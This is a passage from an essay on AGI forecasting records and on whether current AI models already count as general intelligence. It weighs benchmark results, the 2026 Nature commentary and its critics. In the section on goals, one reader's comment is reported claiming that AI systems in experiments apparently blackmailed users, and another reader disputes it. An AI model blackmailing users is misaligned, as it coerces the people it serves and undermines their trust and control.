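| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
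| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025. The score passed it within months and reached 40 percent by the end of that year. He had expected 97 percent in 2030. Most forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so they were off by even more.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. When a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects the same gain each time will guess far too low after a few doublings.

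AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of a panel of experts in 2025 gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

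Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

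The scorecard covers a short period in which progress sped up, so the people who predicted the fastest progress look the most accurate. A slowdown would have reversed the ranking. The scorecard also mostly uses measures that are easy to check, such as test scores and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and they were right. Todd shows that people underestimated progress in particular abilities, which makes AGI somewhat more likely to arrive early, but he doesn't show that a forecast of AGI itself was wrong.

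### Different questions, different failures

Plausibility arguments and forecasts from evidence can't easily contradict each other, because they mostly concern different things.

| | Plausibility arguments | Forecasts from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can AGI exist, and could people build it? | When will a particular ability arrive? |
| What would count against them | A law or obstacle that affects machines but not brains | The date passes, or the trend bends |
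| Response to news | Very slow | Within days for some forecasters, years for some surveys |
| Typical failure | Someone adds a date that the premises don't support | The trend changes, or the measure leaves out something important |

The premises of these arguments don't support a date because they change so little over time. The brain was as physical in 1976 as it is today, and just as much a product of blind evolution. Someone who inferred from those facts that AGI was 50 years away would have predicted 2026 in 1976 and 2060 in 2010. Both predictions can't be right, and the premises don't favour either. We should therefore expect people who rely on such arguments for dates to predict later and later ones, much like the pattern Armstrong and Sotala described.

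Forecasts from evidence do change with new evidence, sometimes quickly. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

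That is a large revision to base on one uncertain estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 to AI, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation turns METR's range into speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.4. At 1.2, AI would be a useful assistant to researchers, while at 2.4 Davidson's feedback loop would be well under way. Others changed their forecasts too, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which also covers the many people who remained sceptical.

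Plausibility arguments have the advantage of being available early. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence in order to establish facts that people will accept whatever they believed beforehand. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. His case also shows that the usual weakness of plausibility arguments is timing. He was right that people could warm the planet, but he expected enough carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to build up at the rate people were then burning coal.

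### Right about possibility, silent about dates?

The history of AI seems to suggest that plausibility arguments were uninformative about dates, but it is partly premature to conclude that they were right about possibility. Recent progress has refuted some specific claims about what machines could never do, such as Landgrebe and Smith's claim about conversation, but only an actual AGI would prove that AGI is possible. Until people agree that one exists, progress just raises the probability that it's possible. Someone who started at 90 percent, and thinks recent progress was twice as likely if AGI is possible as if it isn't, should now be at about 95 percent.

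The part about dates is more accurate, though a little too harsh. "Within centuries" is a vague deadline, but it conflicts with "never", and anyone who accepts it has to give some probability to the next few decades. Cotra combined the same arguments with estimates of computing power and got a range of dates that was too late but didn't rule out the 2030s. Evidence wasn't obviously a better guide over such long periods. Researchers surveyed between 2016 and 2022 had access to every test result and estimated about 2060, which is compatible with Chalmers's view that AI was more likely than not by 2100.

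Forecasts from evidence have been most accurate over one or two years, for abilities that people can measure. The extrapolation of METR's faster trend to week-long tasks is a good example. Such forecasts work less well for AGI, because the abilities still missing may be ones that no test measures well, such as the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

The next big test of a dated forecast comes at the end of 2027. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong. That result would not weaken Chalmers's argument that AI will come within centuries.

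## Does general AI already exist, and would that settle the question?

If AGI already existed, that one example would show that general AI is possible and that people can build it, without any need to argue from brains or evolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared leading AI models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that AI models had likewise already achieved generality, even if later models might be much better.

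### The case in Nature

In February 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can, and conclude that large language models already qualify.

Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, explains their criteria. General intelligence takes breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It doesn't take perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels:

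- At the Turing-test level, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and didn't require the third because few people reach it. They argued that people judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought it was enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

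The commentary also answers a series of objections.

| Objection to calling language models AGI | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different |
| They state falsehoods confidently | So do people, who have false memories and biases |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio |
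| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question can still be intelligent |

### Does intelligence need goals of its own?

The philosophy blog Daily Nous discussed the commentary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and many of the readers who commented were unconvinced. Will Conner, focusing on agency, suggested that anything generally intelligent must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He argued that, if so, language models aren't generally intelligent and can't become so even in principle.

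Conner thought that Chen and colleagues had barely answered this. They warned against confusing intelligence with autonomy just because people have both, and added that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. He pointed out that neither remark shows that *general* intelligence is possible without autonomy. He made a similar complaint about the alien on the radio, which might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He also said that people who think intelligence needs a body usually mean that it needs feedback from an environment, which is a more serious requirement than having arms.

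Another reader replied that AI systems in some experiments had apparently pursued goals of their own, for example by blackmailing users. A third answered that those systems had only produced the kind of text their instructions called for.

Much of this disagreement is about two different abilities, setting smaller goals to reach a larger one and wanting something for its own sake. A worker who has to cut a factory's costs must set herself smaller goals, such as finding which machine wastes the most power. Many cognitive tasks require this ability, so an AGI must have it. AI agents already show it to some extent when they plan and test a long piece of software. Wanting something for its own sake isn't a cognitive task, so a system could match people at nearly all such tasks without it. Conner's requirement is therefore convincing for setting smaller goals but much less so for wanting. Even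 if language models could never form goals, that would be a limit on one kind of program and wouldn't show that AGI is impossible.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, a table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table itself intelligent, only its makers. Such a table would be far larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers that irrelevant because his point is about what the word "intelligence" means.

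He is probably right that intelligence, as most people use the word, depends partly on how a system gets its answers. But if AGI means a system that matches people at cognitive tasks, then only performance matters, and the table would count. His example also assumes that somebody has already worked out all the answers, so it fits language models poorly when they solve a problem that nobody had solved before.

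### Good scores and real ability

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. Early definitions stressed flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models to do well on them.

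They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. Responding to the claim that people make things up too, a commenter at Daily Nous said that a professor, unlike a language model, can say roughly which of her answers are shaky. These are differences in performance, so they count even for someone who judges intelligence only by behaviour.

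Landgrebe and Smith add that some models were trained on the test questions. They cite a study in which commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that the researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the training data. Leading models also scored above 70 percent on one well-known programming test, but only about 23 percent on a newer version that included unpublished code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also harder, so memorisation accounts for only part of the gap.

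### What machines had done by December 2026

The best evidence against memorisation is a correct answer to a question that nobody had answered. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

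A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. By then, few test questions were still hard for AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. METR estimates that recent models succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a working week.

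Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI proofs because they mostly recombined known techniques, and because some of the problems had stayed open only through neglect. Neglect can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since leading mathematicians had worked on it for more than a century and a half. The proof may recombine known techniques, but so do many proofs by people. Chen and colleagues had also assigned this kind of discovery to their superhuman level nine months earlier.

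A result like this removes the impression that great mathematics requires something only people have. But it doesn't refute the Gödelian argument of Lucas and Penrose, which concerns special sentences that a given system can't prove.

### What they still did worse

The same generation of models did much worse at ordinary work, including most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, Epoch AI's real work tasks and METR's tasks that call for judgement. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026), so it remains unclear whether Astra meets the company's economic definition of AGI.

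Memory is another weakness. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same trouble. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes its surprise that the model, which had proved a long-standing conjecture in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard software, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with software that kept its reasoning.

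People can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without special software. But two settings closed most of this gap, so it wasn't a deep barrier. Remembering what one learns for weeks or years is harder, and it is a large part of one definition of AGI.

### The same systems under different definitions

Hendrycks and colleagues award up to 10 points in each of their ten domains. For long-term memory storage, a tester might ask the model for the name of someone it met yesterday or the ending of a story it read last week.

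| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025 because the test covers only what an educated adult can do, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. Success at unfamiliar games might earn some of the three points it lost for on-the-spot reasoning. Most of the other 40 missing points are for memory, perception and speed, so a model could be exceptionally good at mathematics and still fall well short of AGI on this scale.

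The definition's website lists scores for only these two models, so the models of late 2026 have no official score. Khoja, one of the definition's creators, doesn't expect the gaps to last. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that closing them will mostly take ordinary research and engineering, and Khoja has since said that newer models made him more confident of his forecast.

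Adding up points also hides how serious a gap is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, whatever its total. He thinks developers disguise the problem by giving models huge amounts of text to reread or a way to look up notes. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a replacement for the simple average. One way to penalise gaps is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A system with 100 percent in nine domains and 10 percent in the tenth has an ordinary average of 91 percent but a geometric mean of 79 percent. If the tenth score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

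David Duffy, a Daily Nous reader, took a more lenient view. He compared language models to people with certain neurological conditions, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think such a person stops being generally intelligent. Many people would agree, but someone who forgot each day's work overnight would find most jobs very hard. A system may therefore be generally intelligent without lasting memory but still need it to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

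The verdict on the systems of December 2026 depends on which of these standards one adopts.

| Standard for AGI | Does it exist yet? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handles many kinds of task | Yes, for several years | Language models do this |
| Broad and deep ability, judged by behaviour | Yes, if uneven ability is acceptable | Expert results in many fields |
| Matches an educated adult in all ten domains | Not shown | No official score since GPT-5, which couldn't store new memories |
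| Learns new tasks as efficiently as people | In simple games only | Real situations are more open-ended |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Low success on freelance projects |

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself. It calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so machines have it in one sense but not in another. The table fits that description. But if AGI means a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the evidence still suggests that it does not exist. Machines don't match people on most freelance projects or on much of what an ordinary employee does, and those are too many exceptions for "nearly all" to be accurate.

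The achievements also belong to different models, and an existence proof needs one system that has all the abilities. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) doubts there is a natural way to say where one AI system ends and the next begins. In any case, engineers could join several models into one system that passes each task to whichever model does it best. This would combine their strengths but wouldn't add anything that all of them lack.

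### Learning from as few examples as people

The strictest critics say that AGI must learn as efficiently as people do. If a person can learn something from one example, an AGI must be able to as well. By this standard, today's models look very far from AGI. A person might hear or read a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on more than ten trillion, tens of thousands of times as many.

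The chess-master reply in the commentary works only for skills a system already has. Two players of equal strength are equally good at chess, however long they took to learn. But much of what people do involves learning during the task, such as how a new employer's accounts work, and a system that needed a million examples to learn this would fail at the job.

So the important comparison is how fast a model learns *after* training. ARC-AGI-3 measures this by counting a player's moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring squares the efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human benchmark gets a quarter of the credit. Leading models scored below 1 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put GPT-5.5 at only 0.43 percent. R&D World reports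 that by September, Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average than the median human. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a score of 100 percent for Astra's successor in a similar setup.

The test counts moves but not the computing a model does between them, and Astra's runs cost thousands of dollars. A commenter at Leiter Reports would require a machine to match a person while using no more energy and space. He thinks that dropping this requirement is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that people have achieved flight. But a cannonball is unlike a bird mainly because it can't turn, climb or land. If it could do everything a bird does, it would be flying, even if it wasted energy. High costs may keep people from using an AGI, but they don't show that it isn't one.

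Learning efficiency is probably several abilities, too. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls it a crude label and gives four human examples: learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule in a visual puzzle from two or three cases, learning a new job, and spotting the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. Machines now do well at the puzzles and the mathematics but still have difficulty learning a new job.

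*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, lists data efficiency among six missing abilities, along with planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. It says that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with the results on unfamiliar games. Because the post treats all six as research problems still to be solved, it gives a reason to expect AGI later but doesn't support the view that AGI is impossible.

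### Which obstacles are left?

Convergent evolution suggests that memory and tool use aren't very hard to evolve, because separate lineages evolved them. AI's successes provide a similar kind of evidence. When a machine acquires an ability, this shows that no law of nature, mathematical theorem or missing ingredient prevents machines from having it.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some obstacle rules out AGI, and that it is equally likely to affect any one of ten abilities. Machines then master eight of the ten. If only the obstacle could have stopped them, the chance that it exists falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.8), or about 5 percent. If she had instead thought from the start that any obstacle had an even chance of affecting one of the last two abilities, the chance falls only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. The successes should therefore have the least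 effect on people who said in advance which abilities machines would never have, provided machines still lack them.

This evidence is better than the evidence from human evolution in one respect, because people would have noticed if machines had failed at mathematics, whereas nobody would exist to notice if human intelligence had failed to evolve. But it shares a weakness with the evidence from convergent evolution, which is that the successes have a common source. Most recent successes come from neural networks that learned from vast amounts of human writing, and many involve problems whose answers a computer can check. They show much less about abilities that people rarely write down and can't easily test.

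The philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from published decisions, which often leave out judges' real reasons. Sceptics now need to argue this way, by identifying an ability that machines lack and explaining why they lack it. But Leiter's argument doesn't show that machines will always lack it. New judges don't start out knowing their colleagues' unwritten reasons either, and they learn the unwritten part of judging through practice and from what happens to their rulings on appeal.

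The other gaps raise the same difficulty for anyone who thinks AGI is impossible. Brains store new memories for decades and children learn a language from relatively little data, so physical systems can do both. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) examines whether current methods could meet each requirement or face a structural gap they can't close. Even a structural gap would rule out only current methods, and engineers could change the structure.

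Landgrebe and Smith claim that the missing part can never be supplied because the brain can't be adequately modelled. They accept that partial models are possible, and count language models among them, but deny that any model could capture the *total* behaviour of a brain. But AGI only has to perform nearly all cognitive tasks, and a large enough collection of partial models might do that. To rule this out, they would have to identify an important task that no such collection could ever do, and in 2019 they proposed conversation.
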